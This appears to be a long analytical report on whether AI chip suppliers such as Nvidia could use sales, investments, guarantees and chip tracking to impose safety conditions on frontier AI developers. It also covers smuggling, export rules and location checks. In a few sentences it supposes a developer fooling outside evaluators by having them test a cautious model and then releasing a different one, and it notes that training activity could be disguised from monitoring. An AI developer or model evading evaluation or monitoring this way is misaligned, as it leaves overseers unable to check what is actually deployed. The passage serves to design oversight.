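Huang's company earns more when developers hurry, which is a good reason to check his arguments but doesn't show that he disbelieves them. Someone who thinks fast progress in AI is good for the world might well choose to run a chip company. Amodei has interests too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and a slowdown could protect its position. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the developers' warnings as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. But these interests alone don't discredit what Huang or Amodei says about safety.

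### Whether safety conditions would reduce demand

Some conditions wouldn't reduce total orders. In the example with 150,000 chips and orders for 200,000, a supplier that served the more careful developer first would still sell every chip it made.

Other conditions would create some new demand, because safety work uses computing power. Evaluators have to run a model many times to test it, and some monitoring systems use a second model to check the first one's output. 郑 also reports that in early September Huang said cybersecurity was likely to become one of AI's next big uses, since AI speeds up attacks and companies will need AI to defend themselves.

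Suppose a developer uses 40 units of computing power for training and 60 for running models for users. A safety condition delays training and cuts the computing power used for it by a quarter, or 10 units. Testing adds 3 units, and a monitoring model adds 10% to the computing power used to serve users, or 6 units. The developer then needs 99 units instead of 100. If the condition halved training instead, the developer would need 89. A supplier would therefore lose few sales from a condition that requires a lot of checking but causes short delays, and many more from one that stops training for long.

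Investors seem to have accepted only part of Huang's argument. Shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta rose between 12% and 14% on 14 September, according to APA, so investors expected more spending on cyber defence. But chip shares fell the same day, so investors either thought the extra demand for computing power would be too small to make up for a slower race or hadn't considered it.

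A delay in training eventually reduces demand for running models too, because people use AI more as models improve. Luria similarly forecasts that hyperscalers will keep building to meet demand for as long as AI keeps improving quickly. A slower training race might still matter less to suppliers if most chips served users, since developers would need those chips while their next model waited for an evaluation. However, Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows that most of its computing power goes to research and development.

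Export controls provide little evidence of how safety conditions would affect chip sales. They held back Chinese developers without requiring American ones to slow down, and Nvidia's American customers kept increasing their orders. A safety condition on OpenAI or Meta would apply to the companies whose rivalry produces much of the demand for chips.

### A longer expansion against a boom and a collapse

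Suppliers might also prefer a slower race because a fast one could end badly. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at Swissquote, told Reuters that leases, debts and power contracts would remain even if demand for computing grew less than expected. Heavily indebted companies look the most exposed. *美通膨高於預期掀升息疑慮！美股費半跌4.3％、台積電ADR跌3.4％* (張, 2026) reports that on 14 October, after high inflation figures, shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell 15.5% and Oracle's fell 8.9%, while Nvidia's fell 3.2%. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip supplier Broadcom, compared the AI investment frenzy to gambling and said the industry had yet to find a sustainable business model, according to UA.News' *TAIEX in Taiwan falls 961 points amid tech stock sell-off*.

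The table compares four possible decades for a supplier, with future profits discounted at 10% a year. All the profits are invented.

| Path | Yearly profit | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Boom that lasts | 400 for ten years | 2,458 |
| Boom and collapse | 400 for three years, then 100 for seven | 1,361 |
| Much slower race | 250 for ten years | 1,536 |
| Slightly slower race | 350 for ten years | 2,151 |

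Both slower races are worth more to the supplier than a boom that collapses, but the supplier doesn't know in advance whether the boom will collapse. It would prefer the slightly slower race to the boom if it thought the chance of a collapse was above 28%, and the much slower race only if it thought the chance was above 84%. So a supplier with ordinary doubts about the boom might gain from mild conditions on the whole industry, provided that they prevented a collapse, but only a supplier nearly certain of a collapse would want drastic ones.

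Safety conditions are unlikely to prevent a collapse. Outside evaluators wouldn't stop a neocloud from borrowing too much. A supplier that slowed its own customers while its rivals kept selling would give up profits during the boom and still suffer the collapse. Nvidia has committed $390 billion to future supplies, which suggests its executives expect the boom to last.

### The training pauses of 2026

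OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it paused again in late September. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In Nvidia's quarter from late July to 25 October, which covers all of these events, revenue grew by 20% over the previous quarter and was 7% above the company's August forecast of $108 billion. Sales to hyperscalers, which host much of the developers' computing, grew by 23%.

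These totals rule out a large effect on Nvidia's sales but not a small one. If OpenAI or Anthropic had put off an order, another buyer could have taken the chips, leaving Nvidia's revenue unchanged. OpenAI did keep buying, and in November it signed the six-year contract with TensorWave for AMD capacity.

Investors paid little attention to the pauses either. The chip index fell 5% on the day of OpenAI's August announcement, but 聯合新聞網's *台積電ADR大跌4.1% 台指期夜盤挫561點* attributes the fall to bond yields, oil and Anthropic's revenue, which had disappointed some investors. On 28 September, when news broke that OpenAI had shelved a planned model over safety concerns, Nvidia's shares rose because it had announced a record share buyback, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026).

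A short pause gives a developer little reason to change its chip orders. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, the developer still owes its cloud provider rent, and it can use the idle chips for experiments or for serving users. To noticeably affect a chip supplier's sales, a pause would have to last until the developer next decided how much capacity to add, and its rivals would probably have to join.

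## Suppliers as shareholders and lenders of their own customers

Chip suppliers also profit from the race between developers by investing in them. Nvidia has put nearly $50 billion into frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reports that all Nvidia's holdings in other companies were worth $109.7 billion on 25 October 2026, including some in companies that are not AI developers, such as Intel. Much of this is vendor financing, in which a supplier gives a customer money, guarantees or equity and the customer buys the supplier's products. A supplier that has invested in a customer has more to lose by refusing it chips, but may also have more say in how it behaves.

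### Nvidia's shares in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would invest $10 billion each time OpenAI deployed a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Nvidia's chips, up to a total of 10 gigawatts. An investor that pays in stages can stop paying if it dislikes what the company is doing, provided the contract allows it.

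The letter never became a contract. Nvidia (2025) still listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among its achievements that November, but by January the talks had stalled. Nvidia instead agreed to buy up to $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money (Kumar, *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*). The round was to raise more than $100 billion, so Nvidia's share of OpenAI would be at most about 3.6%.

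The new deal no longer ties payments to capacity. It also doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy Nvidia's chips, as Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна* (2026) points out. In March 2026 Huang said that Nvidia would probably never invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

### AMD's warrants for OpenAI

In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, as part of the agreement for six gigawatts of AMD chips. Kumar values these rights, called warrants, at more than $26 billion.

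OpenAI's warrants vest, or become usable, in stages. According to AMD's filing at the time, the first part vests with the first gigawatt of chips, and the rest as OpenAI's purchases grow to six gigawatts. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial milestones, and AMD's share price must reach targets that rise to $600. At that price, the 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

The warrants work like a discount paid in AMD shares, and they make OpenAI a part-owner of its supplier. If AMD stopped shipping, the remaining warrants wouldn't vest, so AMD would lose the sales but no investment in OpenAI. By then, though, OpenAI might be one of AMD's largest shareholders and could vote against managers who imposed conditions on it. The vesting milestones also show that a supplier can tie a reward to more than the size of an order. AMD could have included a safety evaluation among them,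 but it has disclosed no such milestone.

### Nvidia's guarantees for data centres

In September 2025 the neocloud CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Under the order, until April 2032 Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to its own customers. Lenders are more willing to finance CoreWeave's chip purchases if they know Nvidia will pay for idle chips. Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares in January 2026.

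Nvidia offered a similar arrangement in mid-2026 to several neoclouds, which it did not name in its August filing. According to the filing, the neocloud buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity, typically for six years. If another customer offers a better price, the neocloud can rent to that customer instead, and Nvidia may receive part of the revenue. These promises totalled $36 billion in July. Nvidia also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-centre rent in case they default.

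Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to back OpenAI's leases on nine Ohio buildings owned by the developer SB Energy, with a combined capacity of about 4.25 gigawatts. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, down from the $250 billion first discussed (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*). Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

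The guarantee works as follows, according to the contract attached to Nvidia's filing:

1. SB Energy finishes a building and OpenAI's 20-year lease on it begins. Nvidia expects the first to open in the year to January 2029, and it owes nothing before then.
2. Nvidia's exposure grows with each new building and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.
3. If OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses payments and the landlord intends to end the lease, Nvidia can take over the lease, have the landlord look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. Depending on its choice, it may owe the landlord money.
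4. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI reaches an agreed credit rating.

In return, the site will use only Nvidia's computing hardware for 20 years, with limited exceptions. By late October, Nvidia's total exposure from its guarantees was at most $118 billion, and it had not yet had to pay anything, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

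### Stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and the purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia and Microsoft announced investments in Anthropic together in November 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion at a valuation of about $350 billion, which would give it less than 3% of the company. Anthropic planned to start with one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also joined xAI's $20 billion funding round in January 2026. SpaceX bought xAI a month later, so Nvidia now has a stake in SpaceX.

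*Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (Ekonomist, 2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, many of which anyone can download. As the owner, Nvidia could set safety rules for the models on the platform without negotiating with anyone. Those rules would apply only to models that were already trained, and Nvidia has a reason to keep the rules loose. It writes in its August filing that demand for open models promotes the use of its products.

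| Partner | What the supplier provides | Size | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia's money | Up to $30 billion | Shares |
| OpenAI | Nvidia's guarantee of leases | Up to $105 billion | Nearly exclusive use of its hardware at one site |
| OpenAI | AMD's warrants | 160 million shares | Orders of up to six gigawatts |
| Anthropic | Nvidia's money | Up to $10 billion | Shares and a technology partnership |
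| CoreWeave | Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity | $6.3 billion | A customer that can buy more chips |
| Neoclouds in the 2026 scheme | Nvidia's promise to rent capacity | $36 billion | Chip sales and possibly part of the rental revenue |

### One dollar's journey

Suppose Nvidia pays a developer $1 for new shares. The developer spends the dollar on computing from a cloud company, which spends 60 cents of it on Nvidia's chips and the rest on buildings, power and other suppliers. Nvidia records 60 cents of revenue. At a 75% margin the chips cost it 15 cents to make, so its gross profit is 45 cents.

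Nvidia has now paid out $1.15 and received 60 cents, so it is 55 cents short in cash but owns shares that cost $1. It is 45 cents ahead if the shares keep their value, breaks even if they fall to 55% of it, and loses 55 cents if they become worthless, although it has already reported a profit on the chips.

During a shortage the deal is less attractive than it looks, because Nvidia could have sold the same chips to somebody else and earned the 45 cents without buying any shares. The investment is then worthwhile only if the shares themselves earn a good enough return. In a slump there might be no other buyer, and the financing would add a sale. Vendor financing is therefore most tempting when demand is weak, which is also when the customer is most likely to fail.

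Critics call this circular financing, because the supplier's own money comes back as revenue. It can explain only a small part of Nvidia's sales so far. Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was about $362 billion. If 60% of the nearly $50 billion it has invested in frontier developers had come back within that year, that would be about 8% of the total. The guarantees could matter more, because they help customers borrow from others, but the Ohio buildings won't open for more than a year.

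Kress rejects the term. "We're not making loans," she said in August, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*, adding that independent investors assess each deal separately. Her description fits Nvidia's plan for outside investors to put more than $500 billion into AI infrastructure better than it fits the Ohio guarantee, which exposes Nvidia to much the same risk as a loan would. Nvidia also gives some customers with good credit between 90 days and a year to pay. This is partly why the money customers owed it rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in the first half of the fiscal year.

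Nvidia's investments also affect its reported profit. Gains on shares, most of which Nvidia had not sold, made up $7.8 billion, or 11%, of its pre-tax profit in the quarter to July. The Next Web attributes these gains to Nvidia's customers becoming more valuable, but its holdings in Intel and other companies contributed too.

### What a refusal costs a part-owner

A supplier that restricts a customer it partly owns can lose sales and also reduce the value of its stake in that customer. The shortage of chips protects it only from the lost sales. In the earlier example, reselling a refused $4 billion order at a discount cost the supplier $80 million. If the refusal also reduced OpenAI's value by 5%, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion on a $30 billion stake, almost 20 times as much.

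The Ohio guarantee could add to the cost. If Nvidia refused to supply chips for the site, OpenAI would owe rent on buildings designed for Nvidia's hardware but have none to install. The exceptions to the exclusivity might let OpenAI use another company's chips. If they didn't and OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia's refusal could result in Nvidia having to pay the landlord.

These losses would still be small for Nvidia, since $1.5 billion is about 2% of the $65.3 billion it earned in net income in the quarter to October. Nvidia might also recover some of the loss. If OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic or xAI, those companies would need more chips, and Nvidia's stakes in them would become more valuable. An investor in several rivals cares less about which of them wins, so its stakes give it less reason to protect any one of them than to avoid conditions that would slow all of them.

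Export controls can't show how much owning a stake in a customer discourages a supplier from refusing to sell to it. Nvidia isn't known to have had a large stake in any of the Chinese internet companies it stopped supplying, so its losses in China include almost no decline in the value of such stakes. Those losses therefore understate what Nvidia would lose by refusing to supply OpenAI.

### What an investor could ask for

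A supplier that has invested in a customer, or has lent to it or guaranteed its debts, could use the terms of that funding to enforce safety conditions. An investor can ask for information rights, which entitle it to see reports that the public doesn't get. A lender or guarantor can ask for covenants, which are promises whose breach allows it to demand repayment or withdraw support. An investor can also pay in stages and require an outside evaluation before each payment.

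Banks already attach similar conditions to loans for projects such as dams and mines. Under the Equator Principles, which a group of large banks launched in 2003, lenders require the borrower to promise that it will meet environmental and social standards, and they can use the remedies in the loan contract if it breaks that promise. A data centre is also a large construction project that needs outside finance, so lawyers would know how to write a similar clause for one.

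Besides exclusivity, the Ohio contract entitles Nvidia to prompt notice when OpenAI defaults and requires Nvidia's written consent to changes in the lease and power agreements. The published text has no condition on how OpenAI trains or tests its models. Nvidia blacked out some passages, and a separate letter agreement sets out other terms, so there could be an unpublished safety condition. But a company that wanted credit for one would probably have mentioned it. The published terms of AMD's warrants and the announcements about Anthropic don't mention a safety condition either.

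Nvidia's votes would give it little power over these developers. It owns only a few percent of OpenAI and of Anthropic, and has disclosed no seat on either company's board. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its directors, a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares chooses most of Anthropic's, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Nvidia's accounts are further evidence that its influence is limited. Under US accounting rules, a company normally uses the "equity method" to report a stake that gives it significant influence, which usually means at least 20% of the votes. The only companies Nvidia names as equity-method investments are infrastructure financiers.

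An investor can influence a company without having a vote in its decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. This is probably the best evidence that a computing supplier can influence a frontier developer. But Microsoft used its influence to bring Altman back, not to make OpenAI more careful.

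### Developers with other sources of money

A developer can refuse an investor's conditions if another investor will provide the money. In OpenAI's funding round, SoftBank was negotiating to invest $30 billion and Amazon up to $50 billion, so Nvidia was providing less than a third of the money. After a developer goes public, it needs large private investors even less. Huang said in March that Nvidia's investment in Anthropic might be its last chance to invest in such an important company, according to Money.bg.

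Developers also sometimes refuse terms at considerable cost. Money.bg reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 after the two disagreed over issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the label threatened Anthropic's business with anyone who works for the US government. Anthropic wanted tighter limits than its customer did, so the case is weak evidence of how it would respond to a safety condition, but it suggests that a frontier developer may give up money over a question it considers important.

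Guarantees should give Nvidia more bargaining power than shares do, because few companies can credibly promise $105 billion. SB Energy agreed to the Ohio leases only if Nvidia signed, and Nvidia writes that AI developers and neoclouds currently can't get enough finance on good terms by themselves. Some alternatives exist, such as Google, which backed leases for the neocloud Fluidstack in 2025. But a neocloud with a lot of debt would find it much harder than OpenAI to replace Nvidia's support.

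That bargaining power is greatest before Nvidia signs. At least under the published terms, it can't withdraw its existing Ohio guarantee over careless testing by OpenAI. But Nvidia alone decides whether to use its option to support about 3.8 more gigawatts at the site, and it could make an outside safety evaluation a condition of supporting each new building. More such chances are likely, since ABC Color reports that Kress said in November that land, power and buildings would be a priority in future financing deals.

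Nvidia's promises to pay neoclouds for unsold capacity could also make them more willing to enforce a safety condition. A neocloud would normally resist an instruction to turn away an unsafe developer, because its chips might stand idle. A neocloud with such a promise would lose less by obeying. Nvidia would bear the cost of its own condition, but probably not for long in a shortage, because another customer would soon rent the chips. In the meantime, Nvidia could use them for its own research.

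### Who bears the loss if a developer causes harm

A supplier that owns part of a developer has some reason to want the developer to be careful. If an accident with one of OpenAI's models halved the company's value, Nvidia would lose $15 billion on a $30 billion stake. But a shareholder can normally lose no more than it invested. If the accident did $1 trillion of damage and bankrupted OpenAI, Nvidia would lose its $30 billion, which is 3% of the damage. Unless courts made Nvidia itself pay, most of the rest would fall on other people.

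Shareholders also gain when a risk pays off. Suppose OpenAI could skip some safety tests and release a model early, with a 95% chance of becoming 20% more valuable and a 5% chance of a disaster that bankrupted it. Nvidia's expected gain on its shares would be

0.95 × $6 billion − 0.05 × $30 billion = $4.2 billion.

As a shareholder, Nvidia should therefore welcome the gamble, even though outsiders might suffer enormous harm.

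A guarantor gains little when the developer becomes more valuable but can lose a great deal when it fails. If all nine buildings in Ohio were open and Nvidia's exposure were the full $105 billion, a 5% chance of OpenAI going bankrupt would give Nvidia an expected loss of up to $5.25 billion. That is more than the expected gain on its shares, so Nvidia would want OpenAI to run the tests. The guarantee could therefore give Nvidia a stronger reason to care about safety than its shares do, but only once the first building opens.

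The result depends on how much Nvidia could recover by finding a new tenant. If it recovered more than a fifth of the $105 billion, the gamble would again look profitable. Another developer would probably want the buildings during a shortage, but Nvidia might not find one after a disaster that frightened customers away from AI.

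## What a chip supplier can see of how its chips are used

A stake in OpenAI gives Nvidia a reason to care how OpenAI behaves, but Nvidia can act on that reason only if it knows what OpenAI is doing. Chip companies often say they know little about what happens to their products. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang explained to the US Senate Banking Committee why Nvidia could not stop smuggling, saying its chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A supplier could use the same argument to explain why it can't judge how safely a developer uses its chips.

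### Where a supplier loses track of its chips

A chip can change hands several times, and Nvidia learns less each time unless it asks.

| Stage | What Nvidia learns without asking | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a server maker | The maker's name, and the type and number of chips | Who ordered the finished servers |
| Resale | Usually nothing | The new owner and the country |
| Rental through a neocloud | The neocloud's name, and perhaps the size of the site | Who rents the chips and for what |
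| Rental by the neocloud's own customers | Nothing | Which company finally uses the computing power |
| Smuggling | Nothing, or false records | Owner, place and use |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain that begins with sales to computer makers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. But Nvidia publishes how much the hyperscalers spend on its data-centre products, which it could hardly calculate without knowing who ordered most of the servers.

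Resale is harder to follow. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte then confirmed it had shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Neither Bloomberg nor Gigabyte has explained publicly how the servers got from Malaysia to Shanghai.

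When a neocloud rents out its chips, they stay where Nvidia expects them to be, but the user changes. The neocloud signs the contract with the tenant and has no general duty to send Nvidia a copy. Nvidia sets standards for its partner clouds on security, telemetry (automatic reports from the machines) and fleet management, but these concern how the cloud runs its equipment. A tenant can also resell its computing time or train a model on another company's behalf, in which case the neocloud may know only the name on the account.

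### A prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged people linked to the server maker Supermicro with sending servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), a Brazilian report, summarises the allegations:

1. A company in Southeast Asia acted as the intermediary and bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.
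2. The servers left the United States, passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, and continued to China in unmarked boxes.
3. About $510 million of equipment went to China in only a few weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025.
4. The accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors.

These allegations are unproven. If they are true, Nvidia could not have relied on either of its usual sources of information. The server maker should have known the buyer best, but people linked to it were helping the buyer. Inspectors would have found the expected number of machines in the expected place, but the machines were fakes.

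A developer could similarly deceive a supplier about safety by letting an outside evaluator test a cautious version of its model and then releasing a different one. An inspector would therefore have to check that the released model was the one tested, just as an export inspector now has to check that a server contains real chips.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

A foundry receives the complete physical design of every chip it makes, so it knows more than Nvidia about some things. Even so, TSMC failed to notice that it was making chips for Huawei.

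US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that month that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain, because the chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

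Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to that design, and that they probably ended up with Huawei. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The Commerce Department had not announced a fine by then.

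The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), published the same month, a foundry now has to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. According to Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), a foundry could overcome this presumption in three ways, based on BIS's approval of the chip's designer, its approval of the company that packages the chip, or the designer meeting the criteria for an "authorized" designer.

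In November 2026 BIS removed some of these options for designers based in higher-risk countries or owned by companies there. The change also affects some designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorized", so the rule will immediately disrupt their production unless they already have BIS approval.

TSMC had enough information to become suspicious, because it could compare Sophgo's design with Huawei's published products. It would have no similar clue about AI safety, because an Nvidia GPU has the same design whether a careful or a careless developer will use it. TSMC could recognise the user from the design only when a developer designs its own chip, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

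### How many chips smugglers take to China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on the method. The non-profit research group C4ADS traced individual transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. This is a minimum, because it excludes shipments that C4ADS did not find. The $510 million in the Supermicro case is almost 40 times as much, from one alleged scheme over a few weeks.

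The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the US restricted exports of the H20. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

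These quantities are small relative to Nvidia's sales. If every smuggled chip were as powerful as an H100, 140,000 of them would be about 4% of a year's sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2024. They would matter far more to a single developer. At $40,000 per chip, the $510 million of servers could have contained roughly 13,000 chips, or somewhat fewer because the price also covers the rest of the server.

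Nvidia's public statements about chip smuggling changed over a year. In November 2025 CEO Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. A month later Nvidia said it did not see widespread smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*. At the Senate hearing in December 2026 Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips to China.

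Huang gave no volume, so his admission is compatible with Nvidia's weaker claim that smuggling isn't widespread, but it is much harder to reconcile with his claim of "no diversion". According to prosecutors, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers had gone to China six months before he made that claim. He may have believed it, since a supplier that looks only at its direct customers' records can find no sign of diversion. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling by itself.

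### What the export rule of November 2026 makes suppliers find out

BIS published its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is the most detailed attempt so far to make chip suppliers find out who uses their chips after the sale.

The rule's threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

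989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

At 15,832 per chip, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the 12,000,000 threshold. National Law Review (2026) calculates that five racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips also exceed it. At the rack prices given earlier, those five racks cost roughly $16 million to $18 million, a very small order for Nvidia.

A supplier can't avoid the threshold by dealing with several small sites. BIS adds up the access that companies from the restricted countries receive across "linked data centers", which share work over a network as if they were one facility.

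The supplier must also be able to show BIS how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

The presumption about missing information matters most here. A supplier that asked no questions could once say it knew nothing, but now the lack of an answer counts against it. Nvidia had already acted on this principle at least once. It stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over smuggling, after some of its inspections were blocked.

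WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the checks may have to go further, because the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a data centre rents chips to a permitted customer that trains a model for a Chinese company. The law firm also doubts whether BIS has the legal authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress hasn't passed.

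BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. Nvidia has warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. The warning is meant to keep neoclouds within the law, but it is also good evidence that a supplier can influence buyers with whom it has no contract.

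The rule would be of limited help with a safety condition, because it concerns who owns a tenant, not how carefully the tenant develops AI. It also does not cover chips installed in the United States, where frontier developers do much of their computing. For those chips, Nvidia would have to write similar duties into its own contracts, without a legal presumption to make data centres answer.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its signals

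A server maker's records may be wrong, and a physical inspection may find only replicas. Nvidia can also estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message from Nvidia's servers. Reuters described the method in December 2025, when, according to Exame, Nvidia revealed that these response times could indicate the country in which a chip was running.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A message has to travel to the chip and back, so each millisecond of total delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

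maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The reply would take at least 3 milliseconds, and might take 10 because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. A 10-millisecond reply would still show that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

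A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is near the server that queried it. A slow answer proves very little, because network congestion also causes delays. The check is best at clearing honest owners, and investigators would still have to visit the sites that failed it. It is also less useful near a border, where a chip on either side could answer quickly.

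The smuggler could instead have an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur answer for a chip in Shanghai. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its answer with a secret key that never leaves it. The computer in Kuala Lumpur would then have to forward the message to Shanghai for a signature, and the extra distance would lengthen the delay. Nvidia's newer chips carry certificates they can use to sign data. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

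### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres. The owner installs a small program on each server that sends data to a service Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the data covers how busy the chips are, their power draw and temperature, memory errors, and the condition of the links between chips. The program can only read this information and cannot change the server's settings.

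The service can also check that a chip is genuine. The chip signs measurements of its own software and configuration, and Nvidia compares them with the correct values and returns a pass or a fail. A replica server would fail because it contains no chip that could sign the measurements. The check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

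Nvidia built the service mainly to help owners run their machines, and owners could decline to install it. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that a voluntary system was unlikely to do much against smuggling. But in early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the service for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland.

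The service covers little of the market so far. Nvidia says more than 100,000 of its data-centre GPUs use it, while a single data centre in Memphis, which Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, has over 220,000 Nvidia processors. The software can't switch off a chip. Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalty for neoclouds that ignore the requirement.

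Earlier access to scarce chips would be a good incentive for buyers to accept a safety condition. Nvidia offers it to partners in Southeast Asia that accept monitoring, and could offer it to developers that accept a safety audit. But Nvidia's current requirement for neoclouds doesn't apply to American neoclouds or the hyperscalers, which together supply most of the frontier developers' computing.

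### The evidence a safety condition would need

A supplier that received data from its chips could often guess whether they were training a model or serving users. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas demand from users usually rises and falls during the day. A developer could disguise the pattern if it accepted some loss of speed.

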